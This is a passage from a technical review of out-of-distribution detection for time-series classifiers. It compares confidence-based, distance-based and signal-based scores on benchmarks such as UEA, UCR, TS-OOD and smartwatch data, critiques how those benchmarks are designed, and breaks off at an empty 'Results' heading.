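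The same problem appears in much larger classifiers. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained to distinguish the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes on three collections of unseen images. With thresholds set to accept 95% of known images, an average of 66.5% of unseen images were accepted using confidence, and more than 60% using each of three other scores based on the logits (FPR@95). Results were close to guessing for pictures of striped textures, because the networks were often highly confident about them.

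These figures are compatible with Pearce and colleagues' AUROC values, although they look much worse. An AUROC well above 0.5 can occur together with a high FPR@95, and Li and colleagues also used harder data, including ImageNet-OOD, a collection of unseen classes from the same source as the known ones. Pearce and colleagues explain why doubt about the label often increases on unfamiliar images, but the examples of the dogs and stripes show that it does not always increase. The second point matters more for a device such as the watch, because its designers cannot choose which activities the wearer takes up.

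### Does pretraining preserve more features?

One remedy is to teach the network more than its final task requires. Researchers can do this by pretraining it on a large and varied dataset before adapting it to the classes they need. A network that has learned to distinguish a thousand kinds of object may keep features that separate dogs from cats, even if its final task includes only cats.

Pearce and colleagues tested this with a network pretrained on ImageNet. They continued its training (fine-tuned it) on one of five collections (satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers and beans) and used the other four as unseen data. The average AUROC was 0.990 for confidence and almost exactly 1 for the estimate based on features, so the overlap had nearly disappeared.

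Li and colleagues reached a less favourable result using a more direct measure of overlap. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unseen images, which no real detector could do, and tested it on further images from both groups. They argue that if this classifier cannot fully separate the two groups, a score computed without examples of the unseen class cannot do better. They call the gap between the classifier's AUROC and a perfect one irreducible error. Across 12 networks, this error on ImageNet-OOD fell slowly as size and pretraining increased, but it was still over 5% for the largest network, which had been trained on internet-scale data. The best practical score did worse than the linear classifier.

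The studies probably disagree mainly because they chose different unseen classes. Telling a satellite image from a flower takes only crude features, while ImageNet-OOD contains objects much like the known ones. Pearce and colleagues also used a different network and different collections for their pretrained tests than for their ordinary ones, so they can't attribute the whole improvement to pretraining. Li and colleagues' term "irreducible" is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw flat boundaries, and a curved boundary might separate some of the remaining images. Both studies suggest that pretraining reduces overlap, but Li and colleagues' result is the better guide for unseen classes that resemble known ones.

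Pretraining can also make a test easier than it looks. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose suddenly for some of those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while accuracy on the known classes barely changed. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already been trained on the test images.

### Pretrained networks for time series

In their 2025 benchmark of OOD detection on time series, Gungor and colleagues listed the lack of pretrained networks as one reason the task is harder than for images. Such networks now exist, and researchers have begun testing them on unseen classes. The results so far are weak, but none of the tests included a comparison of the same network with and without pretraining.

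McCarthy and colleagues took a network pretrained on accelerometer data and trained it further on recordings of 19 activities, leaving out one activity at a time. Using OpenNet, an existing open-set method, they obtained an AUROC of 0.63 for dragging a heavy bag, 0.70 for riding a tram and 0.73 for running. The results varied widely between groups of participants. Pretraining did not remove the difficulty, and it is unclear whether it helped, because there was no comparison with a network trained from scratch.

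Mussard, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series Representations*, compared three pretrained networks (MOMENT, Mantis and Chronos) with four ordinary ones. They kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained a small network on top. They then adapted each system to unlabelled recordings from a new source, which included unknown classes, and computed the H-score,

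$$H=\frac{2A_CA_U}{A_C+A_U},$$

where $A_C$ is the accuracy on known classes and $A_U$ the accuracy on unknown ones. The score is high only if both are high.

A pretrained network ranked first with two of the four adaptation methods on one activity dataset. An ordinary network ranked first with all four methods on a second activity dataset and on sleep recordings.

These scores measure feature overlap imperfectly, because the new recordings differ from the old ones in more than their classes and because the scores depend heavily on the confidence threshold. With one adaptation method, Mantis scored 8.5 out of 100 on the first activity collection at a fixed threshold. The score rose to 59.6 when Mussard and colleagues set the threshold automatically from the unlabelled recordings. A low score can therefore come from a badly placed threshold even if the network's features separate the classes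 reasonably well.

Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, to recognise three of four common seizure types. They did this four times, leaving out a different common type each time. The unseen classes were the type left out and four rare types that never appeared in fine-tuning.

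For the rare types, the average AUROC was 0.55 when confidence was the score and 0.66 with the Mahalanobis distance, the best of the seven scores tested. For the common types left out, all seven scores gave AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.58. Some of this small success may have come from recognising new patients rather than new seizure types. With one score, the AUROC for generalised non-specific seizures was 0.60 in patients new to the network, but 0.51 in patients whose other seizures were used for fine-tuning.

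The test covers only one pretrained network, which had moderate accuracy on the known types, between 0.55 and 0.74. A stronger classifier might keep more useful features, but some of the overlap may come from the labels themselves. Annotators use "focal non-specific" and "generalised non-specific" when a recording gives no clear evidence for a more specific type. A seizure with one of these labels may have no distinctive feature for any network to keep.

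## How well does confidence separate known from unseen time-series classes?

Studies that Pearce and colleagues cite show that confidence usually gives some warning of unseen classes in images. In an early test on speech, which is also a time series, Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained an AUROC of 0.97 with the TIMIT collection, although they created some of the OOD data in their tests by distorting familiar inputs. Later tests on time series have mostly given much lower values, often close to 0.5. The researchers chose their unseen classes in different ways, which affects how to interpret these values.

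### Other datasets as the unseen classes

Belkhouja and colleagues take the known classes from one UEA dataset and count every sample from another dataset as OOD. They use two datasets from the same field, such as two collections of EEG recordings, for an in-domain test, and datasets from different fields for a cross-domain test. They expect in-domain cases to be more common in practice.

For six of the datasets, they trained a convolutional network and an LSTM, a network that reads a series step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. They then applied ODIN, a method that refines the confidence score. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature and shifts each measurement slightly in the direction that makes the classifier more confident. The shift is meant to raise confidence more for samples from known classes than for samples from unseen ones. The table gives the average AUROC over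 both networks.

| Known dataset | Type of signal | Training samples | In-domain AUROC | Cross-domain AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArticularyWordRecognition | Motion | 275 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| StandWalkJump | ECG | 12 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Cricket | Human activity | 108 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| HandMovementDirection | EEG | 160 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Heartbeat | Audio | 204 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| ERing | Other | 30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

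ODIN's scores on the six datasets average 0.63 in-domain and 0.59 cross-domain, so it detected data from another field no better than data from the same field. Belkhouja and colleagues attribute the poor results to the classifiers, which are less accurate than image classifiers because the datasets are small and the classes are unbalanced.

### Half of the classes in one dataset

Gungor and colleagues object to this design because signals from different datasets can differ drastically in ways unrelated to their classes. Their benchmark, TS-OOD, takes known and unseen classes from the same dataset. In each of 13 UEA datasets, the first half of the classes is known and the second half is unseen. The test data contain equal numbers of known and unseen samples, and both groups have the same sensors, channels and window length.

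The comparison covered three types of network and eight detection methods. The residual network had the best average results, slightly ahead of a transformer and well ahead of an LSTM. Most of the standard methods did poorly, including confidence and two later scores developed for images, ReAct and DICE. Deep feature modelling, which checks how well a sample's features fit those of the known classes, did best. It was also among the six fastest methods, which took between 0.16 and 0.23 milliseconds per sample, so speed is no reason to prefer confidence.

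Gungor and colleagues also tried contrastive training, which teaches the network to give similar features to matching samples, including altered copies of the same sample. It improved the average AUROC by 4.3%, with most of the gain in ReAct and DICE and hardly any in confidence or ODIN. On some datasets, the type of alteration mattered. On Libras, a collection of hand movements, the average AUROC was 0.76 when the alteration warped the size of the signal and 0.61 when it added random noise. This warping was the best of the seven alterations overall, but its average AUROC across datasets and detection methods was only 0.634.

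If inaccurate classifiers were the main problem, detection should improve with accuracy on the known classes. For networks trained with cross-entropy, Gungor and colleagues found that the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.89 for deep feature modelling, 0.71 for the energy score (the logarithm of the softmax denominator) and 0.49 for confidence. If each of the 13 datasets contributes one point, the 95% interval is about 0.65 to 0.97 for deep feature modelling and about −0.08 to 0.82 for confidence, so accuracy may have little to do with how well confidence detects unseen classes.

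The stronger correlations suggest only that a more accurate classifier would improve detection more with methods based on distance or density than with confidence. Gungor and colleagues take them as a sign that distance and density methods suit time series better, but the correlations don't measure how well a method detects out-of-distribution series.

### The choice of withheld class

Four of the 13 datasets in TS-OOD have only four classes, two of which are known to the classifier. For each of these datasets, TS-OOD uses only one of the six possible pairs of known classes, but the choice of classes can greatly affect the results. McCarthy and colleagues' method arranges activities in a tree and scores each sample by how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities at each branch. When they withheld one of 19 activities at a time, the AUROC ranged from 0.898 for dragging a heavy bag to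 0.295 for running. The four lowest results were for running, punching, walking and going down stairs, all of which resemble an activity that remained in the training data.

Unseen classes that resemble known ones are harder for some methods than for others. McCarthy and colleagues compared four methods in detail on dragging, tram rides and running, and each activity was the hardest for at least one method. Benchmarks that withhold different classes may therefore rank the methods differently.

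McCarthy and colleagues also replaced the tree with an ordinary softmax layer and tested this version with and without pretraining, a comparison they did not make for OpenNet. With tram rides, cycling and sitting as the withheld activities, pretraining raised the average AUROC from 0.578 to 0.683 and macro-F1 on the known activities from 0.658 to 0.833.

### Tests across 158 datasets

Lunardi and colleagues returned to using whole datasets as unseen classes, on a much larger scale. They trained a convolutional network called InceptionTime separately on each of the 158 datasets in the UCR archive and the original UEA archive, then used the other datasets as OOD data, one at a time. A pair is near-OOD if both datasets contain the same type of signal and far-OOD otherwise. The table shows the results for confidence (MSP), with far-OOD pairs grouped by type of signal.

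| Group | UCR AUROC | UCR FPR@95 | UEA AUROC | UEA FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Far: human activity | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Far: audio | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Far: motion | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Far: ECG | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Far: spectrographic | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Far: other | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

In the UEA audio group, where the AUROC was 0.15, the unseen sample had the higher confidence in about 85% of pairs. Reversing the score would improve the AUROC for this group but lower it for others, such as UEA motion. The type of signal doesn't reliably predict whether known or unseen samples will get higher confidence, since the AUROC for the ECG group is well above 0.5 in one archive and well below it in the other. Some groups have very little data. The UEA archive has only two ECG datasets,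 with 15 test samples each, and one spectrographic dataset.

The near-OOD AUROC of 0.54 is close to guessing, even though the FPR@95 of 0.67 is better than the 0.95 or so that guessing would give, because unseen samples that pass the threshold tend to have higher confidence than known samples. Of every 100 unseen samples in the UCR tests, 33 fall below the threshold. Each of these has lower confidence than at least 95% of known samples, so together they contribute about 0.32 to the AUROC. The other 67 contribute the remaining 0.22 or so, which means each has lower confidence than a random known sample only about a third of the time on average (0.22 / 0.67).

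A confidence threshold therefore catches a third of the unseen samples easily, but the rest tend to receive higher confidence than known samples. The averages do not show whether these two groups come from different pairs of datasets or occur together within each pair. The second group is the problem for a device, because raising the threshold to catch those samples rejects known samples first.

### The dispute over test design

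Gungor and colleagues consider class splits harder and more realistic, and describe them as the consensus for images and language. That overstates the agreement, because image researchers often use separate datasets instead. Lunardi and colleagues object that class splits leave out the changes in recording conditions that often accompany a new class in practice. They also think class splits are less informative when a dataset has few classes, as many do.

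Cross-dataset tests can also leave obvious traces in the data, because a network accepts windows of only one size and researchers must reshape data from other datasets to fit. Belkhouja and colleagues trim any excess and pad any shortfall with zeros. Their Heartbeat dataset has 61 channels and 405 time steps, while JapaneseVowels, one of the datasets paired with it, has 12 channels and about 25 steps. After padding, only about 1% of the numbers in a JapaneseVowels window are real measurements, so a program could separate the two datasets perfectly by counting zeros.

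Lunardi and colleagues avoid padding with zeros by stretching or compressing each series to the right length and copying channels when there are too few, but this leaves other artifacts. For example, one near-OOD pair consists of PenDigits, which records pen movements over eight time steps, and EigenWorms, which records worm movements over 17,984. Stretched to the length of an EigenWorms series, a PenDigits series becomes seven straight lines, each more than 2,500 steps long. To match DuckDuckGeese, an audio dataset with 1,345 channels, the channels of a two-channel recording have to be copied hundreds of times.

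These traces should help any method that uses the measurements or features directly. In Belkhouja and colleagues' tests, a simple estimate of how likely each window was under the Heartbeat data had an AUROC of 1.00 against both paired datasets. ODIN averaged only 0.71 on the same pairs, even though nearly every number in the unseen windows was zero. The Mahalanobis distance also did far better than confidence in Lunardi and colleagues' near-OOD tests on UCR.

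Cross-dataset tests may therefore overstate how well feature-based methods recognise new classes. Confidence did poorly both in those tests and on class splits, which remove the traces, so the dispute matters more for judging the alternatives to confidence than for judging confidence.

### Labels shared between datasets

Cross-dataset tests also assume that the two datasets share no classes. Belkhouja and colleagues use BasicMotions and Epilepsy as OOD data for each other. According to the UEA archive, Epilepsy contains walking, running, sawing and imitated seizures, also recorded at the wrist. BasicMotions includes walking and running too, so under the label definition those windows are in-distribution even though they come from a different dataset. RacketSports, another dataset paired with BasicMotions, includes badminton strokes, and BasicMotions also has a badminton class.

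Even an ideal detector would have an AUROC below 1 on a pair of datasets that share activities. If half of the supposedly unseen windows are walking and running, and the detector cannot distinguish them from the known walking and running windows, it would rank them correctly only half the time, by chance. Even if it ranked all the remaining unseen windows correctly, its AUROC would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A detector could exceed 0.75 only by reacting to something other than the activity, such as the zeros that fill more than half of a BasicMotions window after padding to the length of an Epilepsy window.

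The UCR archive has closer duplicates. FreezerRegularTrain and FreezerSmallTrain both have two classes, 301 time steps and 2,850 test samples, and appear to differ only in the amount of training data. Lunardi and colleagues exclude only the training dataset itself from the OOD data, so a classifier trained on one Freezer dataset is expected to reject the other. MixedShapes and InsectEPG also come in "regular" and "small" versions. GunPointMaleVersusFemale and GunPointOldVersusYoung seem to contain the same recordings with different labels. Each has 451 series of 150 steps, apparently grouped by the person's sex in the first and by age in the second. A woman's recording therefore has a correct label in the second dataset, even though "female" is not one of its classes.

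These overlaps are too small to explain the poor results for confidence. Lunardi and colleagues' list contains 12 UCR datasets of electrical devices, so each Freezer dataset has 11 near-OOD partners, including its duplicate. A detector that scored 0.5 on the duplicate and 1 on the other ten would average 0.95, far above the 0.54 for confidence over the archive. The overlaps matter more when comparing two good detectors whose scores differ by a point or two.

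Unlabelled periods within a dataset can cause the same problem. McCarthy and colleagues warn that a "null" class may include activities the classifier was trained on, so they prefer to withhold a labelled activity from training.

### The same watch in ordinary use

*Out-of-Distribution Detection of Human Activity Recognition with Smartwatch Inertial Sensors* includes a test that avoids many of these difficulties because the known and unseen data come from the same people and the same type of watch. Twenty people wore a smartwatch during supervised shoulder exercises, which are the known classes, and then for at least three hours of unrelated activities, which are the unseen ones. The researchers left out four exercises in which the arm hardly moves, because they were confused with the unseen activities in early tests. This probably made the task easier than it would be in a real physiotherapy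 programme.

They also withheld activities from two existing collections, SPARS (shoulder exercises) and MHEALTH (general fitness), and tested windows from two to ten seconds long. The table shows the ranges for a convolutional network.

| Dataset | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| New smartwatch data | 98.1–99.9% | 0.75–0.77 |
| MHEALTH | 93.0–95.3% | 0.60–0.73 |
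| SPARS | 86.4–88.0% | 0.78–0.81 |

With eight-second windows, the network labelled 99.9% of the exercise windows correctly, but its confidence separated known from unseen classes with an AUROC of only 0.76. The highest AUROC values came from the dataset with the lowest accuracy. Inaccurate classifiers therefore cannot fully explain weak separation, although they may have contributed to the poor results on Belkhouja and colleagues' smaller datasets.

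A second network, combining convolutional and LSTM layers, had AUROC values between 0.55 and 0.84 across the three datasets. ODIN helped in some tests and hurt in others. OpenMax compares a sample's logits with the average logits of each known class and gives some probability to an unknown class. When applied to the convolutional network, it did much better on the new data (0.90 to 0.92), but with the second network it reached only 0.68 to 0.78. Logits can contain information about unseen classes that is missing from confidence, but how much depends on the network.

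On MHEALTH, the AUROC of confidence rose from 0.60 to 0.86 when a single activity, cycling, moved from the unseen classes to the known ones.

### Ranking and level are different

AUROC depends only on how the samples rank by confidence, not on the confidence values. The table shows three imaginary versions of the watch, each tested on four walking or running windows and three badminton windows.

| Version | Confidence on known windows | Confidence on badminton | AUROC |
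|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.51, 0.53, 0.55, 0.57 | 0.52, 0.56, 0.58 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.9990, 0.9992, 0.9994, 0.9996 | 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 | 1 |

Versions A and B rank the windows identically, even though A is highly confident about badminton and B is unsure about everything, including walking and running. Version C separates the activities perfectly, and a threshold of 0.99 would catch every badminton window. But anyone who read its confidence of 0.97 as a 97% chance of being right would be badly misled. When Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP, they similarly found that softmax probabilities were a poor direct measure of confidence but still useful for ranking familiar samples above unfamiliar ones.

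A low AUROC can therefore come from high confidence on unseen classes, low confidence on known ones, or both. In the smartwatch data, low confidence on a known class contributed. The classifier gave one known exercise, which stabilises the shoulder while the arm is raised, lower confidence than the other exercises, and its scores overlapped with those of the unseen activities. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that confidence reflects doubt about which known label applies. A movement that people perform in different ways, or that resembles another exercise, can get low confidence even though the classifier has trained on it.

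Removing that exercise raised the average confidence on the remaining exercises and lowered it on the unseen activities. Despite these improvements, the AUROC fell slightly, because it depends on how individual windows rank by confidence, which the averages do not determine.

Confidence levels can also change without much effect on how windows rank by confidence. On the new smartwatch data, the second network's confidence values clustered near 1. ODIN and a form of training that penalises very confident predictions both spread the values out. But known and unseen windows still overlapped about as much as before, and neither method consistently improved the AUROC.

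For the same reason, the AUROC of 0.15 in Lunardi and colleagues' audio group shows that unseen samples tended to receive higher confidence than known ones, but not how high that confidence was. The UEA classifiers had an average F1 of only 0.71 on their known classes, so many known samples may have received low confidence. Researchers need to report the confidence values themselves to show whether unseen time-series classes get high confidence.

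### Confidence values on unseen gestures

*An Empirical Study of Open-Set Gesture Recognition on WiFi BVP Features* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports such values for gestures detected by WiFi. A moving hand or arm changes the radio signal, and software converts the changes into a sequence of 16 frames, each showing how fast the body is moving in different directions. Zhao and Wang trained a network on five gestures, from three random starting points, and tested it on six others. All test recordings, including those of the known gestures, came from conditions not used in training, which meets part of Lunardi and colleagues' objection to class splits.

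The classifier labelled 76.9% to 84.3% of the known gestures correctly, with an average confidence of 0.903 to 0.913, so it was overconfident even on known classes. Its average confidence on the unseen gestures ranged from 0.760 to 0.834. Depending on the gesture, it gave 49.7% to 74.3% of unseen samples a known label with a confidence above 0.8.

These values are high, but lower on average than those for known gestures. Accepting every label with confidence above 0.8 would include half to three quarters of the unseen samples. Confidence still gave some indication of which gestures were new, unlike in the UEA audio group, where the ranking was mostly reversed.

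Zhao and Wang then looked for what makes a new gesture hard to detect. The share of its samples that the classifier labeled with confidence above 0.8 accounted for 92% of the variation in AUROC between gestures, while the distance between its features and those of known gestures accounted for 2%. They conclude that the difficulty comes more from the classifier's decision boundaries than from overlapping features.

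The evidence for this conclusion is limited because it covers only six gestures and because the first relationship is partly built in when the AUROC is calculated from confidence. Average confidence on known gestures hardly varied, so a gesture with more samples above 0.8 would almost inevitably have a lower AUROC. The weak relationship with feature distance is more informative, but a single distance between groups of features can hide considerable overlap between individual samples.

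## Can a detector recognise the unseen class?

A classifier's confidence often fails to separate unseen time-series classes from known ones, so researchers have tried scores that use more information. Some methods compare a window's features with those of the training windows. Others model the signal itself, compare it with an average shape for each class, or train the network on recordings from outside the label set. Each method assumes something about how unseen classes differ from known ones, and it fails when that assumption is wrong.

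### Distance from the training features

The watch's two-feature network can assign higher confidence to an unseen activity than to a typical run. Suppose running windows have average features of 0.5 and 2.0, where the second measures how hard footfalls jolt the arm. With the weights used earlier, a typical run has a logit gap of 7 in favour of running and a confidence of 0.9991. A badminton rally full of smashes might have features of 0.5 and 4.0, which would raise the gap to 15 and the confidence in running to 0.9999997. A detector that compares these features with those of the training windows can detect the difference, because the second feature is twice its usual value.

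The Mahalanobis distance does this by describing each known class with its average features and all the classes together with one measure of spread. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, give the formulas. With $h_i$ as the features of training sample i, $N_c$ as the number of samples in class c and N as the total,

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}h_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\;\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^{\top}.$$

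The OOD score of a new window with features h is its squared distance to the nearest class average:

$$s(x)=\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c).$$

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the features vary within the known classes. The formula uses its inverse, so a deviation counts for more in directions where known windows vary little. If the watch's features vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.25, the smash window scores (2.0/0.25)² = 64. For normally distributed features, about 95% of running windows would score below 6, so the detector would flag the smashes easily. An elliptical-trainer session with features of 0.6 and 2.1 would score only 0.2 and pass as running, and no other distance would separate the two activities where their features overlap.

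The formula treats every class as a normal distribution with the same spread. Müller and Hein found that many image networks violate this badly, because the length of the feature vector varies far more than a normal distribution allows. In those networks, short feature vectors got low OOD scores whether or not the image came from a known class, so unseen images with weak features passed as known. Their remedy, Maha++, divides each feature vector by its length before any other step:

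$$\hat h=\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

Across 44 ImageNet networks, dividing by the length lowered the average FPR@95 from 0.425 to 0.349, compared with 0.527 for confidence. It made little difference, or slightly worsened the result, for a few networks whose feature lengths were already well behaved. Dividing by the length also discards information. The smash window and the average run are only 7° apart in direction, so Maha++ could miss the difference that the plain distance caught.

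A nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of a class. Lunardi and colleagues use the single most similar training window, with similarity measured by the cosine of the angle between feature vectors:

$$s(x)=1-\max_i\frac{h\cdot h_i}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h_i\rVert}.$$

The weakness of relying on one neighbour is that a single mislabelled or unusual training window can make everything near it look familiar.

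Deep feature modelling, the most successful method in the TS-OOD benchmark, uses principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the few directions in which the features of a class vary most. The detector keeps only the part of a new feature vector that lies along those directions and measures what is left over:

$$s(x)=\min_c\,\bigl\lVert (h-\mu_c)-U_cU_c^{\top}(h-\mu_c)\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

The columns of $U_c$ are the main directions in which the features of class c vary. If arm swing and footfall strength rise together as people run faster, the features of an exceptionally fast run have almost no component outside these directions, so the detector accepts it. It would also accept an unseen activity whose features lie far out along the same line. Gungor and colleagues tried two other ways to model each class's features, an isolation forest and a one-class support vector machine. The support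 vector version also did well with all three types of network, which suggests that the advantage doesn't depend on PCA alone.

The Mahalanobis distance is also difficult to use with small datasets, because the inverse of Σ exists only if the number of training samples exceeds the number of features by at least C. Lunardi and colleagues' networks have 128 features, and eight of the 30 original UEA datasets have 128 training samples or fewer. StandWalkJump has 12. A program must then replace the inverse with an approximation, and the choice affects what the detector can detect. A pseudo-inverse gives no weight to directions in which the training features do not vary, while adding a small constant to the variances gives those directions very large weight.

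It is also unclear whether a better description of the known classes makes a better detector. Müller and Hein credit Maha++'s success to a closer fit between the features and the normal distributions. But Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance for one ImageNet network with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The fit to known images got worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. A covariance matrix fitted to known classes shows the directions in which known samples vary little, and unseen classes may not differ from them in those directions.

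Distance has done much better than confidence in cross-dataset tests on time series. For ordinary networks trained on the UEA archive, Lunardi and colleagues report a near-OOD AUROC of 0.88 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.55 with confidence. In the audio group, the distance scored 0.999 and confidence scored 0.15. But distance did little better than guessing on the common seizure types withheld from the EEG classifier, which came from the same kind of recording as the training data.

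### Class directions on a sphere

Training a network with the distances between features in mind may help those distances reveal new classes. Lunardi and colleagues' HyperTF is trained this way. It first uses a learned layer to mix the channels at each time step, then makes two versions of the window. One keeps the time order, and the other is a Fourier transform, which gives the strength of each frequency. For a steady walk, the frequency version has a peak at the step rate that hardly depends on where in a step the window begins, whereas the time version shifts with the starting point.

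Two networks of the same design, with separate weights, turn these versions into feature vectors $z_t$ and $z_f$. HyperTF scales each vector to length 1, so that all features lie on the surface of a sphere, and learns one direction $\mu_c$ on that sphere for each class. The model assumes that features of class c cluster around this direction with the von Mises–Fisher density, a counterpart of the normal distribution for directions:

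$$p(z\mid y=c)\propto e^{\kappa\,\mu_c\cdot z}.$$

A larger κ means tighter clusters. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule turns these densities into a softmax whose logits are $\kappa\,\mu_c\cdot z$. Training therefore uses ordinary cross-entropy, once for the time features and once for the frequency features. Another term, $1-z_t\cdot z_f$, penalises differences between the two feature vectors. To detect unseen classes, HyperTF joins the two vectors and applies Maha++ or the nearest-neighbour score.

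Lunardi and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the UEA archive. The table shows near-OOD FPR@95 for the main stages.

| Version of the network | Nearest neighbour | Maha++ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.207 | 0.112 |
| Class directions on a sphere | 0.116 | 0.091 |
| Random cropping of windows added | 0.119 | 0.088 |
| Learned mixing of channels added | 0.102 | 0.059 |
| Frequency version and agreement term added | 0.079 | 0.062 |

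An ordinary network with Maha++ already rejects nearly 89% of the unseen samples. The layer that mixes the channels brings the largest later improvement in that column. The frequency version improves the nearest-neighbour score but makes Maha++ slightly worse on these tests, so the evidence that it helps near-OOD detection is mixed. HyperTF also classifies known samples better than an ordinary network, with an average F1 of 0.817 compared with 0.706 on UEA.

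A classifier's confidence, however, is a poor guide to unseen data. On UEA networks trained with additional outlier recordings, confidence had an average near-OOD AUROC of 0.469 and an FPR@95 of 0.846. Maha++ applied to the same networks had an AUROC of 0.982 and an FPR@95 of 0.049. The networks' features therefore contained information that separated the datasets almost perfectly but was lost in the confidence scores.

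Softmax can give high confidence to a window that is far from every known class, because it depends only on the gaps between logits. HyperTF multiplies cosines by κ = 40 to get its logits. Suppose a window's features have a cosine of 0.3 with the running direction and 0.1 with the walking direction. Neither direction is close, but the logit gap is 40 × 0.2 = 8, so the confidence in running is 0.9997. A distance score would reflect how far the window is from both directions.

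Lunardi and colleagues tested HyperTF only across datasets, where a different sensor or the reshaping of the series could also move the features away from the training data. This result therefore cannot show that the features represent new classes. Measuring how much of the 0.982 comes from the class itself would require withholding classes within a dataset and applying the same two scores.

Small differences between good detectors are also hard to interpret when datasets share labels. The UCR datasets CricketX, CricketY and CricketZ, for example, seem to contain the same umpire signals measured along three axes. On UCR near-OOD tests, HyperTF had an AUROC of 0.939, while SSD+, an earlier method that trains matching samples to have similar features, had 0.938. This difference is little evidence of which method is better at recognising new classes.

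### The seasonal ratio

Belkhouja and colleagues work with the signal instead of a classifier's features. Their seasonal ratio score assumes that every window of a class consists of a fixed pattern plus a remainder:

$$x=S_y+r .$$

The program finds the pattern for running by joining all the running windows end to end and applying STL, a standard method for extracting a shape that repeats at a fixed interval. The interval here is the window length. The program then subtracts the pattern from each running window to get the remainders.

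Next, Belkhouja and colleagues train two conditional variational autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses a window into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. A conditional variational one also receives the class label and can estimate how likely a window is, given that class. One of the two models learns from the original windows and the other from the remainders. When a new window arrives, the classifier chooses a label ŷ, the program subtracts that label's pattern, and the score is the ratio of the two estimated likelihoods:

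$$SR(x,\hat y)=\frac{p(x\mid \hat y)}{p(r\mid \hat y)},\qquad r=x-S_{\hat y}.$$

The detector accepts the window if the ratio lies in an interval around the average ratio of the training samples, and flags it otherwise.

Windows in real data seldom line up. If walking windows begin at different points in a step, peaks in some coincide with troughs in others, which blurs the extracted pattern. A second version of the method therefore aligns each window with its class pattern first, by repeating a time step, averaging several time steps into one or shifting part of the series. A class with several typical forms is also difficult, because the combined pattern may match none of them. Belkhouja and colleagues suggest splitting such a class into subclasses.

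#### Does the ratio follow from the theory?

Belkhouja and colleagues derive the score by writing the likelihood of a window as the product of two factors:

$$p(x\mid y)=p(r\mid y)\,p(S_y\mid y).$$

They argue that $p(S_y\mid y)$ equals 1 for a known class, so the ratio should be 1, and that $p(S_y\mid y)$ differs from 1 for an OOD sample. The second claim does not hold, because the program never estimates a new pattern from the incoming window. It subtracts the stored pattern of the predicted label from every window that gets that label, known or unseen, so $p(S_y\mid y)$ cannot depend on the window.

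Subtracting a fixed pattern simply moves the whole distribution by that amount. The density of a remainder is therefore the density of the window it came from:

$$p_r(x-S_y\mid y)=p_x(x\mid y).$$

With exact densities, the ratio is 1 for every input, even if the pattern is wrong. In the single-feature example, running has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, so the pattern is 4 and the remainders have a mean of 0. A badminton window at x = 10 has a density of about 6 × 10⁻⁹ among running windows, and its remainder of 6 has the same density among the remainders, so the ratio is 1.

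Any separation must come from differences between the two fitted models. Suppose the standard deviation is slightly too high in the model of the windows, at 1.05, but correct in the model of the remainders.

| Window | Estimated density of window | Estimated density of remainder | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 4, typical run | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.95 |
| x = 7, unusual run | 0.0064 | 0.0044 | 1.45 |
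| x = 10, badminton | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.1 |

A 5% error in one model is enough to make badminton stand out. If the other model had the error instead, the ratio for badminton would be about 0.2. Belkhouja and colleagues find ratios for OOD samples both above and below those for known samples. If both models made the same error, the ratio would be 1 everywhere and could not be used to detect badminton.

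Their written algorithm divides the logarithms of the likelihoods, whereas the definition divides the likelihoods themselves. With exact densities, the quotient of logarithms is also 1, except where both logarithms are zero and it is undefined. With the fitted models in the table, it is 1.05 for the typical run and 0.91 for badminton, so one quotient can be above 1 while the other is below 1 for the same window.

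The score can still work as a measure of disagreement between two models, which may agree near their training data but diverge elsewhere. Each autoencoder here also first rescales its input to a common range, which affects windows and remainders differently. But better-fitted models should disagree less, so improving them could make the detector worse.

A single well-fitted density would not be a safe alternative. Li and colleagues give an example in which known samples have a normal distribution with mean 0, unseen samples have a normal distribution with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If the OOD score rises as the exact density of known samples falls, the AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left assigns lower density to larger values, and so achieves 0.92, the best possible AUROC. If the unseen samples had a mean of −2 instead, the same wrong model would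 score 0.08.

#### Results

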